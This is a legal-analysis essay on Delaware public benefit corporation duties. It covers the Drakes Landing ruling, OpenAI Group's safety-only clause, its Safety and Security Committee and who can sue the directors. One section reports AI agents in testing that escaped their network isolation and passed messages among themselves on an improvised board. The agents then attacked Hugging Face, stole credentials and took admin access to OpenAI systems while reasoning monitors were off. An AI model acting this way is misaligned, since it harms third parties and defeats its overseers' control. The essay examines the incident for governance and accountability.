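Delaware created the PBC in 2013. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or plan to soon. But no Delaware court had addressed the fiduciary duties of PBC directors until 29 July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. On that day Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026).

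MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC, lends to international students so they can study in the United States. Its existing loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash on 31 January 2025. In October 2024 it had hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling stock at more than $20 a share, but it failed to raise the money.

MPower already owed nearly $109 million to two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, which together owned 25.5% of its common stock. Tilden Park had designated two of MPower's directors. On 20 January the funds offered $15 million in new financing. On 30 January, the day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a right to convert their existing debt into stock at $2.04 a share, a price that later rose to $2.25. MPower's previous financing round, in 2021, valued the stock at $15.50 a share. Full conversion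 would give the funds nearly 85% of the company and reduce everyone else's share from 74.5% to about 15%.

The board approved the terms but kept the right to look for other offers. Tilden Park's designees did not vote. The board then appointed a special committee of three directors with no personal interest in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian, and told Gordian to look for the same amount of money with much less dilution. It opened the company's records to potential investors on 6 March and gave them until 15 March to make offers. A group of existing stockholders offered to raise $20 million themselves, but Gordian turned them down.

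Holders of more than half the stock demanded a vote on the deal. MPower's chief executive and one of its lawyers had also recommended a vote, but one of Tilden Park's designees had opposed it. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without holding the vote. The funds agreed to lend about $28 million. They gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto mergers, new debt and the hiring or firing of managers.

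Stockholders with nearly 30% of the common stock sued the committee members for breach of fiduciary duty and the funds for aiding and abetting the breach. They objected mainly to the dilution and alleged that Gordian had failed to approach likely investors such as Sallie Mae and SoFi. They did not allege that the deal was bad for students. Cook dismissed the case on the complaint alone and did not allow the plaintiffs to bring the claims again.

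### No duty to get the best price

The two sides apparently agreed that the financing transferred control of MPower and that *Revlon* would have applied if MPower had been an ordinary corporation. They disagreed about what its PBC status changed.

Cook began with an ambiguity in *Revlon*. The Delaware Supreme Court has written that the case creates no new fiduciary duty in a sale of control, which makes it a standard of review. But the court has also written that there is "only one *Revlon* duty", to get stockholders the best price, which makes it a standard of conduct.

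Cook held that *Revlon* cannot apply to a PBC as a standard of conduct, because directors cannot treat price as their primary objective while also balancing it against two other interests. He cited a 2014 article by Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, that reached the same conclusion.

Suppose an AI developer is for sale, and a cautious buyer offers $40 billion in cash while a reckless one offers $44 billion. In an auction, the directors of an ordinary corporation would have to take the $44 billion. Directors of a public benefit corporation may take the $40 billion because they trust the cautious buyer with the technology. They may also take the higher bid, as long as they have weighed what the reckless buyer might do.

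As a standard of review, *Revlon* means enhanced scrutiny. The court asks whether the directors pursued a reasonable end, acted reasonably in pursuing it and chose means that fitted it. Courts examine sales of control more closely because greed and other motives can distort the judgment of directors and their advisers. Cook saw no reason to think those motives disappear in a PBC. A court might therefore ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness, a test he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny. He did not decide whether the test applies, but he wrote that these plaintiffs would almost certainly have lost under it.

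Cook also cited a 2014 article by Frederick Alexander and others, which suggested that a court could check whether the directors had acted reasonably to maximise the total value of a deal, and defer to them on how to divide that value between stockholders and the public. Judges would then not review how much weight the directors gave the mission, whereas under Cook's version they might, within limits. Either test would apply only when control of the company changes hands, so releasing a model would not trigger it.

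### How the safe harbor decided the case

Cook dismissed the claim against the committee under the safe harbor in section 365(b). He required the plaintiffs to allege facts supporting a reasonable inference that the directors did not qualify for it. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee members were disinterested, which left two issues.

The first question was whether the directors were informed, a term the statute does not define. Under the business judgment rule, directors fail this requirement only if they were grossly negligent, which in Delaware corporate law means close to reckless. Under enhanced scrutiny, they fail it if their efforts to inform themselves were outside the range of reasonableness. Cook did not decide which test applies to a sale of control, because the plaintiffs failed both. They admitted that they could not show gross negligence. Under enhanced scrutiny, he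 reasoned that because PBC directors must consider three interests, a plaintiff must allege that they failed to inform themselves about all three. The complaint that Gordian should have searched harder for a better deal concerned only the stockholders' money, so it was not enough.

In a later brief, the plaintiffs argued that the committee had done no balancing, since nothing in the record showed any. Cook rejected the argument because the plaintiffs had not made it in their complaint and had no specific facts to support it. He added that they could have used section 220 of Delaware's corporate law to ask for the company's records before suing. The directors therefore received the statute's protection without having to show that they had done any balancing.

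The other issue was whether any person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. Cook treated this as a question of waste, an old corporate-law test that is met only if a company gets essentially nothing for what it gives up. MPower got money it urgently needed, and the plaintiffs had not alleged waste.

The claim that the funds aided a breach also failed, because section 365(b) treats a qualifying director as having satisfied their duties, which left no breach to aid. Glover and Korn (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, note that the wording can protect outsiders who dealt with the board. If the San Francisco directors qualified, a large customer that had pressed them for an early release would not be liable for aiding a breach of their duties. A controlling stockholder could still face a separate claim over its own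 conduct.

Cook also discussed section 144, a more general safe harbor that the legislature amended in 2025. It protects a transaction in which a director or officer has a conflict if disinterested directors who know the material facts approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. A court then cannot award damages or block the deal because of the conflict. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, point out that section 144 covers both PBCs and ordinary corporations. In response to it, the plaintiffs argued only that the committee had acted in bad faith. Cook thought a plaintiff might conceivably show bad faith by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance, although another part of the PBC statute limits that argument in claims for damages. These plaintiffs had not alleged this, so he would almost certainly have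 dismissed the claim under section 144 as well. He did not need that ground to decide the case, so his remarks about it do not bind later courts.

The plaintiffs made concessions and failed to seek records, which limits how much one can infer from their defeat. Glover and Korn warn against reading too much into the decision for that reason, and because a higher court may disagree with it.

### Would the same reasoning protect a mission?

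The *Drakes Landing* plaintiffs wanted more money for stockholders, and the directors used MPower's status as a PBC to defend themselves. No reported Delaware decision appears to address the opposite complaint, that a PBC's board did too little for its public benefit. Cook's reasoning would help a plaintiff making that complaint on one point, but on others the plaintiff would be no better off than the stockholders who lost, and might be worse off.

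If section 365(a) forbids a rule that share price comes first, it also forbids a board policy that only share price matters. On that reading, a director who told colleagues that the safety mission was only for publicity and that the board's job was to raise the share price would be describing a breach of the standard of conduct.

The requirement to be informed is harder to apply to directors who studied profit but not safety. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) reads the opinion as requiring a plaintiff to allege that the directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests. Glover and Korn read it the same way. Taken literally, this reading would protect a board that studied its revenue forecasts but never opened the safety report, because a stockholder could allege that the directors were uninformed about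 only two of the three interests. That result seems wrong, because directors can't weigh an interest they know nothing about.

A later court could avoid that result because Cook made the point only while applying enhanced scrutiny, which would not normally govern a decision to release a model. A court reviewing that decision would more likely ask whether the directors were grossly negligent. Ignoring a report on a product's main danger could be grossly negligent even if the directors knew the finances well. A plaintiff would still need evidence of what the directors read, so the company's records would matter.

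Boards can prepare for this kind of suit. Greco and Guarnera recommend that minutes and board papers show that the directors considered each of the three interests. A board that follows this advice will usually look informed. The advice may also do some good, because directors who have to put the testers' warning in the minutes are at least likely to read it.

The ruling seems to favour profit on the last part of the safe harbor. Waste concerns what the company receives in exchange for what it gives. A board that sacrifices safety for revenue always receives the revenue, so it could hardly ever commit waste. A board that sacrifices revenue for safety may receive nothing of financial value. Unlike the first board, it would then have to argue that progress towards the public benefit counts as something received. That argument would probably succeed, because the benefit is part of the company's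 stated purpose.

The statute's wording does not require that imbalance. Cook took the waste reading from *Glazer v. Zapata* (1993), where the test was whether a business person of ordinary, sound judgment could conclude that the corporation had received adequate consideration (enough in return). Section 365(b) uses the phrase "ordinary, sound judgment" but does not mention business people or consideration. A court could read it as a test of whether any sensible person would approve the balance the directors struck, including the harm to outsiders. Cook did not have to consider that reading because the plaintiffs had not addressed the issue.

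### A three-month delay in numbers

Suppose the San Francisco company's finance staff estimate that waiting three months would cost $300 million in profit. The testers estimate a 4% chance that the model enables a major cyberattack if the company releases it now, and a 1% chance if it waits. An attack would cost the company $1 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, and would cost everyone else $15 billion.

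The delay lowers the chance of an attack by three percentage points, which on average saves the company $30 million (3% of $1 billion) and everyone else $450 million (3% of $15 billion). The company would therefore spend $300 million to save $30 million from the stockholders' point of view, or $480 million if everyone's losses count equally.

The answer therefore depends on how much the directors care about other people's losses. Let *w* be the value they place on a dollar lost by an outsider, compared with a dollar lost by the company. For simplicity, *w* covers both the people affected and the safety mission. The delay is worth its cost if

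30 + 450*w* > 300,

which means that *w* must be more than 0.6. Directors who value an outsider's dollar at 70 cents should wait, and directors who value it at 50 cents should release. Section 365(a) does not set *w*, so either board can say that it balanced the interests.

The safe harbor would probably apply as follows if a stockholder sued.

| What the directors do | Does the safe harbor protect them? |
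|---|---|
| Read both estimates, value an outsider's dollar at 50 cents and release the model | Yes. They are informed and disinterested, and the company gets the revenue. |
| Read both estimates, value an outsider's dollar at 70 cents and wait | Yes. A sensible person could spend $300 million to prevent larger expected losses. |
| Know that the testers have written a report, but release the model without reading it | Probably not, if a court finds gross negligence. Cook's remark about all three interests gives them a defence. |
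| Wait three months without asking what the delay will cost | Probably not, for the same reason and with the same defence. |
| Read both estimates and release the model, although three of the five directors own a supplier that earns $50 million from a launch this quarter | Not the three owners. The other two can still qualify. |
| Read both estimates and release the model, while all five own ordinary amounts of the company's stock | Yes. Under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself create a conflict over balancing unless it would in an ordinary corporation. |
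| Wait three months after the testers report that more time would not reduce the risk | Doubtful. The company gives up $300 million and may get nothing for it. |

The directors in the original San Francisco case read the testers' report and discussed it for an afternoon. If they also had a reasonable estimate of the cost of waiting, they would very probably qualify. Their decision might be bad, but a short meeting is not reckless when the directors have read the important documents.

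Directors who fall outside the safe harbor lose its automatic protection, but they have not necessarily breached a duty. The court then applies its usual tests. In the supplier example, most of the board had a personal interest in the launch, so the directors would probably have to prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company. That test is hard to pass, but it applies because of the conflict of interest, and a board without one could make the same decision and keep the safe harbor.

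The two readings of "ordinary, sound judgment" lead to different results only in extreme cases. Suppose the testers put the chance of an attack at 20% if the company releases now, and still 1% if it waits. The delay would then be worth $190 million to the company and $2.85 billion to everyone else, against the same cost of $300 million. Releasing now would still leave the stockholders $110 million better off on average, but the directors could justify it only if they valued an outsider's dollar at less than four cents. On Cook's reading, they would keep the safe harbor because the company received revenue in return. If the phrase has its everyday meaning, a stockholder could argue that no person of sound judgment would approve the release.

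## OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety

Under the balancing requirement, the San Francisco directors could wait three months or release the model now, and Delaware law would probably protect them either way. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation is stricter, because its directors must not consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this rule among the commitments the state's attorney general secured before agreeing not to object to the restructuring.

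### The wording of Article III

The safety and security clause is in Article III of the certificate, which Fried and Reiter reproduce. The article begins with the public benefit that every PBC must name. OpenAI Group's benefit, defined as the Mission, is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. The word "safely" appears only in the next sentence, where the company "may also" support efforts to develop and distribute the technology safely. A director who thinks humanity gains most from early access to a model can therefore rely on the Mission as easily as one who wants to delay its release.

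Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings and removed the last references to safety in its 2025 form. The legal text changed less than this suggests. In *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin read out the nonprofit's 2020 certificate. It already stated the purpose in almost the same words and mentioned safe development only as something the nonprofit "may also" support.

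The clause opens by describing the board as "having considered the appropriate balance of the factors" mentioned earlier, apparently the three interests in section 365(a). Who considered them, and when, is unclear. If the board had to do so before each decision, directors would have to weigh the stockholders' financial interests and then obey an order not to consider them. The phrase makes more sense as a record of a balance the company struck once, when it adopted the certificate. The drafters probably included it to answer the objection that the clause violates section 365(a).

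On safety and security issues related to "the OpenAI enterprise", the board "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Harm to a hospital, for example, still counts, but only because its patients and staff are part of the humanity the Mission is meant to benefit.

Suppose the San Francisco company had this clause. Waiting three months to release the model would cost the company $270 million on balance and save everyone else an expected $450 million. The directors would ignore the company's loss, so the expected saving would be a reason to wait. But they would also count losses to customers, who are part of humanity. If customers lost $500 million in benefits by going without the model for three months, directors who considered only the Mission could still release it.

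A director could also argue that revenue pays for research that benefits humanity. The clause bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests, but it does not clearly bar them from considering the company's need for money to pursue the Mission. On this reading, directors could consider profit as a means to the Mission, whereas in *McRitchie* they could consider safety only as a means to profit. A board that wants to release a model could easily make this argument, because almost any profitable release helps fund worthwhile work.

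Under the last sentence, directors who follow the rule "comply with their fiduciary duties", and no director or officer can "have any liability whatsoever" for complying or helping others to comply. An investor who lost money because the board halted a model would therefore have great difficulty suing. The clause sets no penalty for a board that breaks the rule, so ordinary law would have to supply one. Fried and Reiter note that another article of the certificate exculpates directors who have no personal conflict of interest. The rule is addressed only to the board, although its protection also covers officers, so an executive who runs a dangerous test without asking the board has not directly disobeyed the rule.

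### Whether a certificate can suspend the balancing requirement

The main argument that the clause is valid rests on section 141(a), which lets a certificate change how a board runs the company. Under the Delaware Code, if a certificate does this, the duties that the chapter imposes on the board "shall be exercised or performed to such extent" as the certificate provides. The balancing requirement is in the same chapter, so section 141(a), read literally, lets a certificate set how far directors must balance. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the clause as "consistent with Section 141(a)", which suggests that the drafters relied on it. Laster's remarks in *McRitchie* on clauses that redirect directors' duties also support the argument.

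A second basis is section 102(b)(1), which allows a certificate to define, limit and regulate the directors' powers as long as the provision is not "contrary to the laws of this State". Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by public-interest lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, quoted this section in a letter to the two attorneys general. The letter asked for a certificate that put the mission first in every decision, which would have gone further than the clause OpenAI adopted. The PBC scholar Michael Dorff also signed the letter.

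A third argument is that directors must balance the three interests, but that OpenAI Group already does so. Section 365(a) requires directors to manage "the business and affairs" of the company in a manner that balances those interests. It sets no weights, and it does not obviously require a fresh balance in every decision. A company could give the mission full weight on safety and give profit heavy weight in pricing, hiring and advertising, and its management as a whole could still be balanced. The investors also bought their shares on those terms.

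The opposing argument relies on the wording of the Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024). Under section 365(a), the board "shall" manage the company in a manner that balances the interests, with no exception for certificates of incorporation. Section 365(c), which limits the consequences of failing to balance, does have such an exception, since it applies "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". The legislature could have included similar words in section 365(a), and their absence suggests that companies can't opt out of the duty to balance.

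The general provisions of Delaware corporate law may not override section 365(a). The Delaware General Assembly made PBCs subject to those provisions "except to the extent" that the special subchapter differs. If section 365(a) requires balancing and section 141(a) would allow a company to abandon it, section 365(a) should prevail. Section 102(b)(1) does not allow a company to abandon balancing either, because it excludes provisions contrary to Delaware law. Section 141(a) can also be read more narrowly, as a rule about who performs the board's duties rather than whether anyone has to.

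*Drakes Landing* gives this side some support. Cook held that the balancing requirement stops directors from putting the stockholders' price first, and it could also stop them from pursuing only the public benefit. But his holding concerned *Revlon*, a rule that judges made for every company, and he had no term before him like OpenAI's clause, which the company's investors accepted.

Of the three arguments for validity, the one about the company as a whole seems the strongest, because it doesn't require a court to let a certificate override the statute. It is weaker if a court asks whether the directors balanced the interests in a particular decision, because the word "solely" in the certificate forbade them to. Validity is an open question, although a judge might be reluctant to strike down a clause that two attorneys general demanded and sophisticated investors accepted.

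OpenAI might have had less trouble with the clause if it were an ordinary corporation. Section 365(a) would not have applied, and the clause would have depended only on the freedom that Laster described in *McRitchie*. But the company would have lost the PBC statute's protection for decisions outside safety, where its directors also want to consider the mission.

### What a court could do with the clause

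No reported decision appears to address the clause. How much its validity matters depends on what the board did.

Suppose OpenAI Group's board halts a profitable model and an investor sues. The clause's last sentence protects the directors if the clause is valid, and the section 365(b) safe harbor very probably protects them if it is void, so a court could dismiss the suit without deciding whether the clause is valid. The directors would still need to know roughly what the halt would cost, in case the court held that the ordinary balancing requirement applied.

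Suppose the board releases a risky model to earn revenue for stockholders, and a stockholder sues for neglect of the mission. The directors have broken the clause if it is valid, but if it is void, they can reply that they balanced the interests and chose profit. They would then be arguing that their own company's certificate is unlawful. That would be embarrassing, since OpenAI agreed to the clause to get its restructuring approved, but it would not make the clause valid.

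A court could also interpret the clause to fit the statute. It might treat the opening words about balance as a continuing requirement and read "solely" as giving the mission very strong priority. Directors could then consider the stockholders' interests in an extreme case, for example if a tiny reduction in risk would bankrupt the company. This reading would preserve most of the clause but depart from its plainest words.

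### The duty in the old LLC

The mission had a firmer legal basis before October 2025. Because LLCs can waive fiduciary duties by contract, OpenAI's operating agreement could replace the usual duty to investors with a duty to the mission. The agreement had to keep only the promise of good faith and fair dealing implied in every contract, and no balancing requirement applied.

According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI told investors it would be wise to view an investment in the company "in the spirit of a donation". They conclude that fiduciary duty did not prevent the nonprofit's directors from harming investors. During the crisis of November 2023, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the board that its duty could not be to let the company die. One director answered that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". That answer was probably correct about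 the directors' duties, whether or not it was wise.

OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have given up nearly all of this. It would have created a PBC with the ordinary balancing requirement and a separate nonprofit with no control over the PBC. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the final version a substantial improvement on that plan, but still a loss compared with the LLC.

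| | The LLC, 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI Group, since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the mission comes first | In every decision | On safety and security issues |
| Source of the rule | A private operating agreement | A public certificate of incorporation |
| Possible conflict with a statute | None, because LLC law allows it | Section 365(a) |
| The nonprofit's role | Managed the business through a company it owned | Appoints directors, can remove them, and holds approval rights |
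| The OpenAI Charter of 2018 | Ranked above profit in the operating agreement | Describes how the company will pursue the mission, but is not in the certificate |
| Artificial general intelligence | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | The company can sell it |
| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap |

The Charter's best-known promise is to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful, like-minded project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. 80,000 Hours describes the promise as still binding, but Not For Private Gain says it would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate. The restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group to publish the Charter as the principles it will use. The attorneys general can cite that requirement, but a director's duty under the certificate does not include the Charter.

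One thing improved. The operating agreement was private, while anyone can read the certificate.

### What counts as a safety and security issue

The scope of the clause depends on the phrase "safety and security issues", which OpenAI has not publicly defined. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the phrase includes everything members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, and decisions of OpenAI Group's board "with respect to such matters". Any question the committee takes up therefore counts as a safety and security issue, but this definition is of little use for deciding whether other questions do.

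The rule surely covers testing a model for dangerous abilities and deciding whether to release it. It is less clear whether it covers lobbying against a safety law, accepting a Pentagon contract, or adopting a training method that makes a model cheaper to run but harder to monitor, since these are business decisions that also affect safety. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. Fried and Reiter expect its scope to be wide because safety issues are likely to arise in many AI projects, and they think directors will often be free or even obliged to ignore profit.

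Interpreting "safety" broadly would strengthen the mission but make the clause more vulnerable to legal challenge. If nearly everything an AI company does is a safety issue, the directors almost never balance the three interests, and it is hard to argue that OpenAI Group balances them as a whole. A court that wants to uphold the clause therefore has a reason to interpret it narrowly.

Many decisions involve safety and business together. A launch date, for example, affects both the risk of an attack and the year's revenue. The board could decide in two steps. It would first consider only the Mission and ask whether the model is safe enough, and then ask whether launching it is good business. This would be workable and fairly faithful to the rule's text, provided the directors did not let expected revenue influence their answer about safety.

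### The committee's approval right

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, so its members act as directors of a nonprofit and not under section 365(a). The memorandum confirms that the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but can attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. OpenAI says the committee's role is to govern safety and security practices across the organisation.

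The memorandum also required OpenAI Group and the Foundation to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The contract must be consistent with practice before the restructuring. A board resolution of 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's authority. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the resolution, so outsiders have to rely on the few lines quoted in the restructuring agreements to work out what the committee can block.

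Until recently, it was doubtful whether a contract could give a stockholder this much power. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), Laster considered an agreement that required an investment bank to get its founder's approval before taking many important actions. He held that section 141(a) required such extensive limits on a board to be in the certificate of incorporation. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed his decision because the plaintiff had sued too late.

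Section 122(18), the 2024 amendment behind the contract in *Masimo*, already lets a company promise a stockholder that it will not take specified actions without the approval of that stockholder or someone else. The company must receive something in return, and the contract cannot contain a term that would be unlawful in a certificate of incorporation. The Foundation is a stockholder, and a certificate could lawfully require its approval before a release. The committee's right therefore seems valid in principle, although the unpublished terms could contain a legal problem.

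Even if the clause fails and a court holds that OpenAI Group's directors must balance all three interests on safety, the committee could still give the mission some protection by refusing to approve a model. Fried and Reiter point out that the Foundation, as the controlling stockholder, may owe fiduciary duties to OpenAI Group when it uses its blocking rights. They doubt that those duties would restrain it much, since even the ordinary balancing requirement lets profit come second.

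The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. He said its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than the wording of any agreement, but nobody outside OpenAI knows which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about.

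The committee has modest resources for its job. In November 2025 its four members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All were part-time directors, and the last three also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer with Not For Private Gain, thought they were quite a good team but told 80,000 Hours that leaving the work to four volunteers without staff would be "a big failure mode".

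### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's reports, an outside investigation and press coverage.

In May, models in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment meant to prevent it. By 12 May, agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on a board they had improvised. A team at OpenAI noticed this that month but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".

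On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, incidentally erasing the message board, and resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but roughly 700 of them joined a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face that involved more than 17,000 actions. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

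OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police. OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July. It later called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations. In August it paused a significant share of the training and testing for its next model, Astra, until that work met stricter security rules. It also promised to update its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

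OpenAI said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the message board in May, the advice of 27 June or the decision to resume on 7 July. All of the committee's known delays were to releases, and Kolter testified about them before the break-in. The agents did their damage during testing, when nobody was asking the committee to approve a launch.

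### What a plaintiff would have to show

A stockholder who relied on the safety and security clause to sue over the break-in would have to prove something more specific than poor safeguards.

It should be easy to show that the decisions concerned safety and security, because they were about how to contain a model that can find unknown software flaws and whether to keep testing it after it had escaped.

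A plaintiff would find it harder to connect the decisions to the directors. As far as the public record shows, employees decided not to stop the evaluation in June and to resume it in July, while the clause is addressed to the board. Delaware courts hold directors responsible for failures of oversight only if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious risks, or knew of a warning and consciously ignored it. One OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". That remark would help a plaintiff only if other evidence showed that the board received reports of those incidents or had no system for receiving them.

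The plaintiff would then have to show that the directors considered something other than the Mission. This is probably the greatest obstacle, because the clause controls which interests directors consider, not how competently they consider them. A board that thought only of humanity but badly misjudged the danger would have complied with the clause, although the ordinary duty of care would still apply. Suppose the directors had read in a July board paper that stopping the tests would push Astra's launch behind a competitor's and lower the share price, and had let the tests continue for that reason. That would be strong evidence of a breach, but no such evidence has become public.

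Even then, the directors could argue that staying ahead of less careful developers serves humanity, and that a delay would have harmed the Mission as well as the share price. A judge would have to decide whether they honestly believed this or were using it to justify serving the stockholders' interests. The minutes would be important evidence, as would any sign that the directors had asked what the tests might do to outsiders.

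### Not For Private Gain's assessment in September 2026

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain published an assessment of OpenAI's compliance with the restructuring agreements. Of the 20 commitments it rated, it judged OpenAI compliant with five, presumed it compliant with eight, and considered it potentially noncompliant with three, including the safety and security clause. It rated the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

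It doubts compliance with the clause because the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents "call into question" whether the company gives safety enough priority. That justifies asking questions, but bad results are weak evidence of what the directors considered. The authors are not neutral, since they had campaigned against the original restructuring plan, but they credit OpenAI where they think it has done well, including for the committee's delays.

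The assessment has stronger evidence about the nonprofit's capacity. It found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee OpenAI Group, although the agreements entitle it to staff and resources from the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", although its committee can halt any release. By the assessment's count, six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Nine of the ten also sat on OpenAI Group's board, and the Foundation had until late October to name a second director who did not.

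The assessment also criticises OpenAI for falling behind its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards for the most dangerous class of models before building one. It classified Astra as having critical cyber capabilities without having added them, and devised them as it went along. Breaking an internal policy does not by itself breach the clause, but it would give a plaintiff a reason to ask why the directors let the company proceed and whether the launch schedule influenced that decision.

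The restructuring agreements require an annual report on OpenAI Group's progress toward its mission, and the first had not appeared by early September 2026. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires public reports "at least annually" but sets no exact date, and the first anniversary of the restructuring fell on 28 October. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what it counts as a safety and security issue, when the committee has used its powers, and what the committee knew before the break-in. It also asked for the relevant terms of the approval contract and the board resolution of September 2024.

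## Who can sue a public benefit corporation's directors, and for what

Delaware law imposes a duty on the directors of a public benefit corporation, but it lets very few people enforce that duty and limits what they can win. A stockholder of OpenAI Group might therefore be unable to sue its directors, even with proof that they put the share price ahead of safety.

### The 2% rule

Under section 365(b), the people a public benefit is meant to help have no claim of their own. This excludes the hospital attacked with the San Francisco company's model. It also excludes an AI safety charity and the testers who asked for three more months, unless they own stock.

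Most stockholders own too little stock to sue on their own. Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. At a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so plaintiffs need only $2 million of stock if the company is worth more than $100 million.

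*Senate Bill No. 47*, the 2013 Delaware act that created the PBC, applied this threshold only to derivative suits. A smaller stockholder could therefore argue that the claim was personal and needed no minimum holding. In 2020 the Delaware General Assembly extended the threshold to all suits, including individual ones.

A plaintiff who meets the threshold must still satisfy the usual conditions for a derivative suit. Section 327 requires the plaintiff to have owned stock when the directors made the decision being challenged. A campaign group that first buys shares after a dangerous release can't bring a derivative suit over that release, even if it buys $2 million worth.

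*The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) suggests that Delaware's attorney general could sue if OpenAI departed from its duty to humanity. That is right about the nonprofit, but section 367's stock-ownership requirement has no exception for public officials. An attorney general who owned no stock apparently could not sue OpenAI Group's directors for failing to balance the required interests, although a state pension fund with enough shares could.

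### The price of a lawsuit at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* in October 2026. It went public the next month at $83 a share, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). At that price, $2 million buys 24,097 shares. The company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, so without the $2 million alternative a plaintiff would have needed about $30 billion of stock.

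Many funds and early employees must own at least 24,097 shares, but few would sue for the money. Someone with $2 million in a company worth $1.5 trillion owns one part in 750,000, so if a disaster cost the company $1 billion, that stockholder's share of the loss would be about $1,300. The likely plaintiffs are people who care about the mission and lawyers who hope a court will award them a fee.

The number of shares a plaintiff needs also rises when the price falls, so it becomes harder to qualify after a disaster, when a stockholder has the most reason to sue. If a disaster halved the price to $41.50, the 24,097 shares would be worth $1 million, and a plaintiff would need 48,193.

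OpenAI Group is unlisted, so a plaintiff needs to hold the full 2% of its shares. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the company and $10 billion for a 2% holding. If the company is now worth $1 trillion, a 2% holding is worth $20 billion.

Very few holders can meet that test alone, and those that can have little reason to sue for the mission:

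- **The OpenAI Foundation** is the holder most clearly committed to the mission. It doesn't need to sue, because it can replace OpenAI Group's directors at any time. It is also unlikely to sue, because nearly all of its own directors sit on the board it would be suing.
- **Microsoft**, with about 27% at the restructuring, is an investor and a business partner. It would more naturally complain that the board had been too cautious. It could also use a mission claim as leverage, for example by alleging that a contract with a rival cloud provider endangered the public.
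- **SoftBank**, the Japanese investment group, completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, which would be about 8% of a company worth $500 billion. Fried and Reiter report that it had made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped-profit company with one that had no cap. A suit for more caution would be out of character.

Current and former employees could combine their shares to sue, but at the October 2025 valuation they would need $10 billion of stock, equivalent to a thousand people with $10 million each. Employees have acted together before, though not to make the company more cautious. In November 2023, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Former employees are more promising plaintiffs. Some of them, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, filed a brief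 in Elon Musk's lawsuit urging the court to take OpenAI's original nonprofit form seriously. But a shareholder suit would be harder to organize than a brief, because many wealthy people would have to sue the company on which their wealth depends.

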